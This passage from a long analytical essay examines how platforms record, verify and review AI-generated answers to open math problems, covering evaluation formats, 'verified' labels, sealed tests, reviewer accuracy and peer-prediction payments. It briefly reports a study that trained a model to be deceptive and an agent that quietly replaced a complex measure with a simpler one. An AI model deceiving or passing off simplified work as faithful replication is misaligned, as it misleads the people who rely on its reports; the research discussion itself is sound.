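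Every answer in this format is also supposed to have a score. One of the project's converters, which reads files from a widely used evaluation program, gives unscored answers a zero and marks them incorrect. That default may be reasonable for an exam, but on UQ it would mark GPT-5's 88 unreviewed answers as wrong. An open platform needs a separate entry for "not yet judged", and fields for human help and for the evidence that a question is open. Contributors to Every Eval Ever could put this information under "additional details", but they don't have to.

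### How much is missing?

The same coalition built Evaluation Cards, a website that makes these records easier to read. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, explain that it shows readers four things about a result:

| Signal | What the site looks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the settings needed for a rerun are there |
| Completeness | How much of the expected documentation exists |
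| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone independent reported the score |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different setups or reporters differ by more than 5% |

Reuel and colleagues checked about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. For ordinary tests, the only settings required were the maximum length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. On 180 pairs of model and test that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders gave about 17% of the settings and developers gave none.

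Independent repeats are also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, different organizations had used the same measure on the same model, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, since the 5% threshold is the same however many questions a test has.

The newer figures on the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* are somewhat better: 78% of the 134,652 combinations have at least one undisclosed item. Reporting may have improved, but the change may also come from new results added to the site or from a different list of required items.

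Evaluation Cards doesn't test anything itself. It relies on contributors to say honestly whether they are independent of the developer. A result can be wrong even when every setting is filled in. The site is in beta. The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* advises readers to treat a score as "a claim, not a fact" and to cite the date of the snapshot they used.

Showing which details are missing would help on a platform for unsolved questions, but the list of details would have to change. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing the model's temperature setting, but needs to know which version of the question the proof answers. The site's method of summarizing results wouldn't work there either. It shows the median when a model has several scores on one test, and there is no useful median of "valid" and "invalid".

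### Rebuilding a test from its description

*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) presents a format for describing the test itself, with a problem file and a solution file. The problem file contains what every participant gets, such as the questions, along with the requirements for a solution and the method for measuring it. A solution file links to the problem and adds the model, its outputs and the results.

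They hope this will let people repeat a test without the original code, which often stops working as other software changes. An AI coding agent reads the description and writes a new program. If the new program gives a similar result, that is better evidence than running the old one again, because rerunning the old code would repeat any mistakes in it.

Benjelloun and colleagues tried this on five benchmark papers, with one model from each. Human experts judged that an agent implemented 97% of the measures correctly when it worked only from the descriptions, and 90% when it worked from the papers. The whole difference came from one paper on brain scans, so the trial is weak evidence that the format works better than a well-written paper. The agent also had up to three hints from people, and it sometimes replaced a complicated measure with a simpler one, which a careless reader could mistake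 for a successful repeat.

A program can check that a solution file supplies everything the problem file requires, but not that the description matches the original test. When an agent wrote the descriptions from the papers, it missed three settings in one description. The format is also at an early stage. Benjelloun and colleagues say wide use will probably depend on conferences requiring it and platforms supporting it.

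Of these formats, this one would need the least change to handle unsolved questions. The problem file could contain the 2014 tiling question, including the comment about mirror images, and require coordinates that a particular program accepts. Many people could then submit solutions to the same question. For a question with no such program, the file could require reports from two specialists, but an agent couldn't reproduce the specialists' judgment from a description.

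### What does "verified" mean?

In February 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, launched Community Evals, which lets anyone propose a test score for any model that has a page on the site. The score appears on the model's page and on the test's leaderboard. Only the test, the task and the score are required, so people can submit a score without linking to the evidence.

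According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the "community" label means that someone has proposed the score and the model's owner hasn't yet accepted it. "Verified" means that the score comes with a valid code showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service using Inspect AI, an open-source evaluation program. A developer therefore can't get the "verified" label by entering a better score. But the label doesn't show that the answer key is right, that the model hadn't seen the questions in training, or that the submitter hadn't run the test several times and chosen the best result.

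Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), which announced the feature, says that the badges "prove that the results can be reproduced". A single run under known conditions makes a result much easier to reproduce, but only a second run can show that it is reproducible.

Other sites use "verified" differently. On Evaluation Cards, a result gets a "verified" checkmark if it arrives through the organization's own Hugging Face account, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*. The checkmark confirms who submitted the result, but a developer can earn it for a score that nobody else has checked. On UQ, "Verified" means that people have judged the answer to be correct. A reader who moves between the three sites could easily think a result has been checked when only its sender has been confirmed.

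A model's owner can close proposed scores and hide results on the model's Hugging Face page. The site keeps a history of changes, but most visitors won't look through it, so an unwelcome score may have little effect there. Closed models are a bigger gap, because the tool that copies results from Every Eval Ever leaves out models with no Hugging Face page, including many of the most capable ones.

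Community Evals began with four tests. By March 2026, OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* covered 11 tests, but only for open models. InfoQ (2026) reported that the feature was in beta and that Hugging Face didn't intend it to replace closed evaluations.

For an unsolved question, a neutral host is useful because it can run the model, even though it can't tell whether the answer is correct. Outsiders then no longer have to rely on the developer's account of the prompt, the tools or the amount of human help. First Proof's organizers achieved the same thing by running the systems themselves.

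Kaggle, a Google-owned site known for data science competitions, has a feature called Community Benchmarks that lets anyone write a task, run it on models from several developers and publish a leaderboard. Aaron and Risdal (2026), in *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*, say that the site stores the exact outputs and interactions so that others can audit them. Access to the models is free up to a limit, so people without a budget can repeat small tests.

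The author of a task decides what counts as a pass, and other people have to trust that rule or read the code. *Kaggle is making AI benchmark creation effortless* (Kang and Wang, 2026) reports that users had created more than 10,000 tasks by June 2026. This is far more activity than UQ has had, but the figure doesn't show how many of those tasks anyone else checked. Since June, users have also been able to describe a test in plain language and have a coding agent write it, so the task's author may not have read the rule closely either.

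A Kaggle task could test an answer to an unsolved question if a program can recognize a solution, as with the tiles. For other questions, the stored conversation would still be a good record of the answer. It would show whether the model had searched the web and whether a person had steered it.

### Sealing a test in advance

All of these systems work best when outsiders can see the questions. PeerBench, a prototype that Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, describe, keeps them secret at first. It works as follows:

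1. A contributor writes a private test and a program to score it, and posts a hash of both. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file.
2. The contributor puts the test to the registered models, keeps their answers and reports the scores.
3. At least three reviewers look at a small part of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
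4. The test eventually retires. PeerBench then publishes it with the answers, scores and reviews, and never uses it again.

Once the test is public, anyone can recalculate its hash. If it matches the one posted earlier, the contributor didn't change the test after seeing how the models did. But a matching hash doesn't show that the answer key was right or that the contributor kept the test secret. They could have given it to someone at an AI company before posting the hash. Contributors and reviewers therefore put up collateral, which they lose if PeerBench finds misconduct. Wohnig and colleagues also expect tests that favor one model to stand out, because their scores will disagree with those from other contributors' tests.

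PeerBench gives some tests more weight than others:

weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (reputation / 100)

The reputation part can't exceed 0.6 (0.3 × 2), and a negative weight counts as zero. If reviewers rate a test at 1 and its contributor has no reputation yet, its weight is 0.7. A test rated at 0 still gets 0.6 if its contributor has a reputation of 200 or more. A high reputation can make up for a mediocre test. This protects the ranking from strangers, but it also makes an established contributor's account worth buying or misusing.

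Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings agree with the consensus. That may work for judging whether exam questions are clear, but it would be a bad way to judge proofs. A reviewer who noticed a fatal error that the others had missed would lose reputation, at least until the others changed their minds. A platform for unsolved questions could instead reward reviewers whose verdicts hold up later, though it might take years to find out which ones do.

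The paper presents a design and a working prototype but no results from large-scale use, so nobody yet knows whether collateral and reputation would deter people with a lot to gain from a ranking. The hash is the part most clearly worth adopting. Someone who has solved an open problem could post a hash of the solution on Monday and the solution itself a month later, and anyone could then confirm that the solution existed on Monday. This would settle some disputes about who solved a problem first, but it would not show how much of the work an AI did.

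### Public answers or hidden ones?

PeerBench hides its tests because published questions and answers end up in training data. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. Every major language model they tried could give a lot of information about the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets.

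Under that rule, nobody can run a fair test twice. Even a first run on a hosted model sends the questions to the developer. Sculley and colleagues accept this. When a test can't be both reproducible and unleaked, they prefer one that hasn't leaked. Outsiders would repeat the procedure with new questions. Sculley and colleagues recommend competitions, in which many teams attempt the same new task during a limited period. The researchers had all worked at Kaggle, which runs such competitions, so they had an interest in recommending them.

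There is evidence that reusing a test can do less harm than people expect. Researchers had tested models on the same ImageNet pictures for years, but when others tested those models on new pictures, the ranking stayed much the same. However, those models had learned from a fixed set of training pictures, while a language model learns from a large part of the web, which may include the test.

Outsiders can't find the mistakes in hidden tests. FutureHouse could audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam only because they were public. If the exam's makers had kept them private, the errors in the answer key would probably have lasted longer, and models would have kept losing points for correct answers. Secrecy can also hide a bias toward one developer's models. Even Kaggle's experienced organizers have made mistakes that competitors found. In a contest to detect artificial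 signals in radio telescope data, the files' timestamps revealed which ones contained a signal.

Evaluators have proposed several compromises:

| Compromise | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish each test after its last use | Anyone can eventually inspect it | Errors can affect the ranking until then, and someone has to keep writing new tests |
| Test all models at once on the same hidden questions | No model benefits from an earlier leak | Developers have to wait, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare |
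| Show reviewers a random sample of a hidden test | Some faults come to light early | Reviewers may miss faults outside the sample or leak what they see |
| Publish practice questions and hide the final ones | Developers can study their models' mistakes | Outsiders still can't inspect the questions that count |

PeerBench plans to use all four in some form, though its prototype mostly tests models as they arrive, because developers want quick results. How much a random sample reveals depends on its size. If 5% of the questions in a large test are faulty, reviewers who see 20 of them have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one faulty question:

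1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

With five questions, the chance falls to about 23%. A reviewer may also read a question without noticing that its answer in the key is wrong.

Unsolved questions avoid much of this conflict at first, because there is no answer to leak. A platform can publish the question, its history and all the failed attempts. Discussion can still give later models useful hints, so the record of each answer should include the date and whether the model could search the web. Publishing a solution spoils the question as a test for later models, but it is clearly worth doing, because the people who asked wanted an answer and others need to see it to check it.

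A platform could post only a hash of a result while other models try the question, and publish the result afterward. But passing readers couldn't help until then. If Feng and colleagues had posted a hash when they found the old solution to Problem 333, they could have proved when they found it, but Barreto still wouldn't have known that the problem was already solved.

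## Who will do the reviewing, and can it keep pace?

An AI system can now write a proof much faster than a specialist can check it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved, or made progress on, 372 open problems. Almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to OpenAI's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly estimate in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000.

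First Proof had 30 referees for 39 solutions in June. At that ratio, 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees. The reading could also take longer, since one manuscript is 199 pages long, while the human proofs in that round of First Proof were at most eight.

### What outsiders have checked so far

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 others that needed repairs. Mistakes were therefore known in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2%, but readers had spent only four days looking for them.

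About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. These should be the quickest to check, but Xena's post describes two jobs that remain for a reviewer. The first is to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, which can mean reading a lot of code. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

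The second job is to run the code. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was too big for the reviewer's computer, so Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A volunteer without access to a machine like that could not have done the check.

One of the most important results in the October release is easier to check. The result is that the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Leech and colleagues report that someone has already replicated the check.

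Another paper, 62 pages long, presents a proof that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two results from the same release that were still unconfirmed on October 10. A referee who found no errors in the paper would therefore have confirmed only that the theorem holds if those two results are correct.

Ansätze, the community platform that Jiang and colleagues built, is designed to show this kind of dependence. If a reviewer finds an error in one result, the platform flags the results that rely on it. It also shows separately whether a model has accepted an argument, whether Lean has checked it, and whether the formal statement matches the intended one, so visitors can see which check is missing. So far the developers have tested the software with artificial examples, which doesn't show whether people will do the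 missing checks.

Nearly 400 of OpenAI's manuscripts have no Lean code. If each took one specialist a working week, reading them all once would take about eight years of full-time work. Some may take longer because they are badly written. theHigherGeometer quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". In another post, theHigherGeometer quotes a reader who found most of the papers hard even for experts, but said Claude produced a better-written version of one on request. Rewriting may be the easiest way to help reviewers, though it could introduce mistakes.

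Some mathematicians started reading papers that no one had assigned them. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment from Roman Sauer, who recognized a technique from his own work in the solutions to two very different problems. He could probably check those steps faster than almost anyone. Within a month, six mathematicians had founded MathHelm, a forum for researchers, to examine the papers, according to 知识分子's *六位数学家创建“数学之舵”，剖析OpenAI的722篇论文* (2026). Even so, Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) summarizes a report in The Verge that mathematicians will need years to make sense of the release.

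AI could also write Lean code for the remaining papers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) like the idea of formalizing mathematics on a large scale, but warn that a poorly done effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. If AI wrote the definitions as well as the proofs, reviewers might no longer have to read the proofs, but they would have to check thousands of unfamiliar definitions.

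### How much of Bolzano's work did people read?

Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, report both how many answers their system produced and how many they selected for people to assess. Language models collected open problems from research papers. Bolzano, a system of several AI agents, then tried each one for two or four rounds, with some agents proposing arguments and another criticizing them:

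| Source of the problems | Attempts | Selected for people to assess | Counted as solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent preprints in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 250 | 90 (estimate) |
| Papers accepted to STOC 2026 | 420 | 41 | 4 (confirmed) |
| Earlier papers from STOC and two similar conferences | 900 | 57 | 40 (estimate) |
| A combinatorics workshop | 880 | 137 | 80 (estimate) |
| Total | 3,800 | 485 | 214 |

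People were asked to assess only 13% of the attempts. Nobody systematically reviewed the other 3,315, and Zámečník and colleagues acknowledge that some may contain useful results. Most of the 214 solutions are estimates based partly on language models' judgments, although the team says feedback from many of the papers' authors suggests the estimates are reasonable.

The four confirmed solutions come from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The source papers' authors verified them but reviewed only the main idea of two.

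Bolzano used the same model and the same number of rounds on the STOC papers as on the recent preprints. The team counted 36% of the selected preprint answers as solutions, but only 10% of the selected STOC answers. The STOC questions may have been harder. The difference may also come from the counting, because for STOC the team reported only results it had checked carefully and the authors had verified, so some of the other 37 selected answers could also be correct.

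Sending answers to the people who asked the questions is a sensible way to find reviewers. They know the field and want the answer, and some plan to include Bolzano's results in revised versions of their papers. But this may not work for long if many systems' answers are sent out this way. An author who lists five open problems at the end of a paper could receive fifty proposed solutions from ten systems, most of them wrong.

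### Limiting what reviewers receive

Organizers can also reduce the number of papers that reach reviewers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules, an author can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

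The rules did not keep the total down. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, but the public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* showed 1,665 in November 2026. There might have been more without the limit on submissions per author, but such a limit can't do much when more people are submitting.

The video may be more useful. An author who understands the proof can make one quickly, and reviewers can watch it before deciding how closely to read the paper. First Proof's penalty for wrong solutions has a similar purpose. An open platform could also ask for a video, but people could easily evade a limit of five answers each by opening more accounts.

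### What three uncertain reviewers can establish together

A reviewer who isn't sure about an answer can still provide useful evidence, especially if others review it independently. Suppose three reviewers each give the right verdict 77% of the time, an illustrative figure, and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.457 + 0.409 ≈ 0.87

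So the majority is right about 87% of the time. With five such reviewers, it would be right about 92% of the time.

On unsolved questions, the low base rate makes even 87% less impressive than it sounds. Suppose these reviewers judge 10,000 answers, of which 500 (5%) are correct:

| Rule for accepting an answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads it and approves | 385 | 2,185 | 15% |
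| At least two of three approve | 433 | 1,276 | 25% |
| All three approve | 228 | 116 | 66% |

A majority vote finds more of the correct answers than a single reviewer does, but three quarters of the answers it accepts are wrong. Requiring all three reviewers to approve removes most of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the correct ones. A platform that wants to label answers "verified" would probably prefer the stricter rule, but should keep the answers on which reviewers disagreed so that someone can return to them.

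These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes have nothing to do with one another. Now suppose that one answer in five contains a trap that fools all of them, such as a false step that everyone in the field takes for granted. On the other answers each reviewer is right 96.25% of the time, so each is still right 77% of the time overall. The majority is then right about 80% of the time:

0.8 × (0.9625³ + 3 × 0.9625² × 0.0375) ≈ 0.80

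The gain over a single reviewer shrinks from almost ten percentage points to less than three. Adding a hundred more reviewers wouldn't raise the figure above 80%, because they would all make the same mistakes.

Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In Gonzalez and colleagues' tests, all seven AI judges missed the same circular argument. A panel of seven models is therefore a much weaker check than seven independent reviewers.

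People who learned from the same textbooks can share blind spots too. Discussion lets one referee explain an error that the others missed, but it also lets a confident referee talk the others into a mistake. Organizers can get some of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgment by collecting each person's verdict before the discussion begins.

### Can reviewers be graded without an answer key?

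A platform would like to know which of its reviewers are reliable, and normally it would compare their verdicts with ground truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without it. Their example came from anesthetists who had assessed the same patients before surgery and sometimes disagreed. Applied to reviewers of AI answers, the method works as follows:

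1. A program takes the majority verdict on each answer as a first guess at the truth.
2. It compares each reviewer's verdicts with that guess to estimate how often the reviewer makes each kind of mistake.
3. It works out again how likely each answer is to be correct, giving more weight to the reviewers who seem more reliable.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

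There is a shortcut for three reviewers, and *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a version of it to combine unreliable sources of labels for training data. Suppose that half the answers are correct and that Ann, Ben and Cara judge them correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Ann and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. They disagree the other 26% of the time, so the difference between the two rates is 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.32 for Ann and Cara, and 0.24 for Ben and Cara.

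If their errors are independent, each of these differences is the product of two numbers, one for each reviewer. A reviewer's number is twice their accuracy minus 1, so Ann's is 0.8, Ben's is 0.6 and Cara's is 0.4. An organizer who knows only how often each pair agrees can therefore recover Ann's number:

√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8

Ann's accuracy is (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90%. The same method gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cara, so the organizer has learned how accurate all three are without knowing whether any particular answer was correct.

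This works only under assumptions that hard questions tend to break, such as that reviewers' errors are independent. The three reviewers who all fell for the same traps were right 77% of the time, but the formula would put their accuracy at 97%. They agree very often, and the formula counts even their agreement on the traps as evidence that they are right.

The method also assumes that reviewers are right more often than wrong. If Ann, Ben and Cara had accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, every pair would agree as often as before, and the organizer couldn't tell the difference. Reviewers are unlikely to be wrong that often on ordinary questions, but on a hard one, a fluent argument with a well-hidden error might fool most people who read it.

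The shortcut also needs each reviewer to be about as good at recognizing correct answers as wrong ones, and it works best when there are similar numbers of both. But most answers to unsolved questions are wrong. Suppose three reviewers each reject 95% of answers at random, without reading them. Each pair agrees 90.5% of the time, a difference of 0.81, and the formula puts their accuracy at 95%. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2014) avoid this in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* by measuring how much reviewers agree beyond what their overall approval rates would produce, which would be zero for these three. But when only 5% of answers are correct, this quantity is about a fifth as large as when half are, so an organizer needs more answers to measure it.

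Even when the assumptions hold, the estimates need a lot of data. If Ben and Cara have judged 100 of the same answers, their difference of 0.24 could easily come out as 0.14 or 0.34 by chance. Few specialists will review 100 research-level proofs, let alone the same 100 as two colleagues.

A platform could get better estimates by including some answers whose status it already knows, such as proofs that First Proof's referees have approved or rejected. These would expose reviewers who don't read the answers and might reveal traps that many reviewers fall into. Reviewers would have to be kept from recognizing the known answers, and checking each one would take time that could have gone to an unreviewed answer.

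### Paying reviewers by comparing their reports

Grading reviewers does little good if they don't make an effort. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to encourage careful and honest reports when nobody can check them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed paying people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. If the others report honestly, each person can expect to earn the most by doing the same.

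Paying reviewers just for agreeing wouldn't work, because if most answers are wrong, two reviewers can agree every time by rejecting everything. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) avoids this problem by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. In a simple version, two reviewers each earn a dollar if they agree about the same answer, and each lose a dollar if the first reviewer's verdict on a second answer matches the second reviewer's verdict on a third. Two reviewers who reject everything gain and lose a dollar each time, so they earn nothing.

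Suppose instead that both reviewers read carefully and are right 90% of the time. If half the answers are correct, their verdicts match 82% of the time on the same answer and 50% of the time on two different answers, so each earns an average of 32 cents. If only 5% are correct, they also reject most answers, so their verdicts on different answers match 76% of the time and the average payment falls to 6 cents. A platform for unsolved questions would therefore have to offer about five times as much to give reviewers the same incentive to read carefully.

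Reviewers can also earn money by agreeing on something irrelevant. If two reviewers both approve the longer half of the answers and reject the shorter half, they agree perfectly and earn 50 cents each, more than they would for careful reading. They don't need to conspire, because length is easy to notice. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied this problem in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* and concluded that it can be better to check a few reviews against a trusted verdict and base payment on those checks alone.

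Language models have made it possible to apply peer prediction to written reviews. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, used a model to measure how well one review of a paper predicts another. For papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Such scores could help a platform discourage reviewers from pasting in a chatbot's opinion, although newer models may be harder to distinguish from people.

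In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to the models' own answers, rewarding a model when its answers helped to predict other models' answers. After they trained a model to be deceptive, this reward restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when a very small model calculated the reward. They could measure the improvement because their test questions had known answers. On an open question where most models produce the same false lemma, the reward could favor answers that repeat it.

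### What brings reviewers back?

Most people who review answers on open platforms aren't paid, so they need another reason to do it. Some want to know the answer, as did the askers who helped UQ and the authors who replied to the Bolzano team. But people can lose interest over time. The ten questions UQ lists as most popular date from 2013 to 2021, and someone who needed a lemma for a thesis in 2013 has probably finished the thesis without it.

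Curiosity and company can keep reviewers involved for longer. Wouter van Doorn, the fourth most prolific commenter on the Erdős Problems site, told Quanta Magazine that it had "honestly changed my life". He used to work on mathematics alone, and now people write to invite him to join them. He also enjoys working through a model's proof until he has a simpler and more general version. That version is easier for other people to check, though he may not think of this work as reviewing.

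Mathematicians who check a proof can also get new ideas from it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind OpenAI's 372 results could do many new things with them. But some people resent being given the work. Aaronson quotes a group called the Association for Human Mathematics, which says, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." He disagrees with the group and notes that it speaks only for its members. The complaint is still relevant to a platform that relies on volunteers, because they can decline to review.

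Credit usually goes to the person who solves a problem. Erdős offered prizes from $10 to thousands of dollars for solutions, and a foundation has promised to keep paying them. Someone who finds a fatal error in a claimed solution, or a forgotten paper that already contains the answer, gets at most an acknowledgment. Reviewers on the Erdős site sometimes become co-authors, as Tao did with Barreto and Price, but this only rewards people who help a proof succeed, because a failed proof doesn't lead to a paper.

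Fear of losing credit may also keep experts from commenting. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can set off a rush of AI-powered attempts to solve it. Researchers may therefore stop sharing promising ideas. A reviewer who explains in public how to repair a proof gives that idea to everyone with a good model. Writing only "there is a gap on page 6" might be safer, but it is less helpful.

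Access to models could be offered in return for reviewing. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company is giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. A reviewer could use one to search for earlier solutions or rewrite an unreadable proof, but could also use it to produce ten more proofs for others to read, which is usually more exciting and earns more credit. So free access would help with the backlog only if it came with a request to review.

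Paying for reviews would probably attract more reviewers, but it would also attract people who submit careless reviews from several accounts. For difficult proofs, a platform would do better to hire people whose work it knows.

### Why did one site fill up while the other stalled?

Thomas Bloom added comment threads to the Erdős Problems site in August 2025, the same month that UQ opened. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems on the site had changed from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months before that, or between five and six a month. From the end of October 2025 to August 2026, the number of solved problems grew by about 145, or around 15 a month. That increase may include problems that were already solved when Bloom added them, and it includes work by people as well as AI. On UQ, models had solved ten questions in August 2025, and the total was still ten in June 2026.

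The narrower range of subjects on the Erdős site is one likely reason, but there are several others.

The Erdős site already had readers when the threads opened, because Bloom had been adding problems for more than two years. UQ had to attract visitors and persuade them to review at the same time. It also reposts questions from Stack Exchange, where specialists in each subject can already discuss them.

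People who post claimed solutions on the Erdős site usually care about them. Van Doorn and Barreto, for example, both answered their critics within days. On UQ, the organizers produced most of the answers by running models on the whole list, so a visitor who finds a gap in, say, Gemini's analysis of a graph game has nobody to discuss it with and may reasonably wonder whether anyone will read the review.

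The quality of the answers may also affect whether people keep reviewing. About 90% of the UQ answers that people checked were wrong, even though they had passed the automatic screen. Someone who reads three of them will probably find that all three are wrong, and may stop reviewing. Many claims on the Erdős site are also wrong, but a visitor there who finds an old paper or repairs an argument can see the problem's status change.

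Bloom also kept adding problems to the Erdős site and updating their status, while UQ's site changed little after its launch and its leaderboard fell out of date. The stronger models of 2026 might have given UQ's reviewers more correct answers to confirm. Users of the Erdős site tried new models as soon as they could get them, so some of that site's growth may be due to better AI rather than to its community.

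We can't tell from two cases which of these explanations is right, because the sites differ in all of these ways at once. A small experiment could help, in which UQ's team randomly chooses half of GPT-5's unverified answers, writes to the people who asked those questions, and finds someone who understands each answer well enough to defend it. If those answers got many more verdicts than the rest, UQ's problem would be one that its organizers can fix. If they didn't, the subjects or the quality of the answers would be more likely causes.
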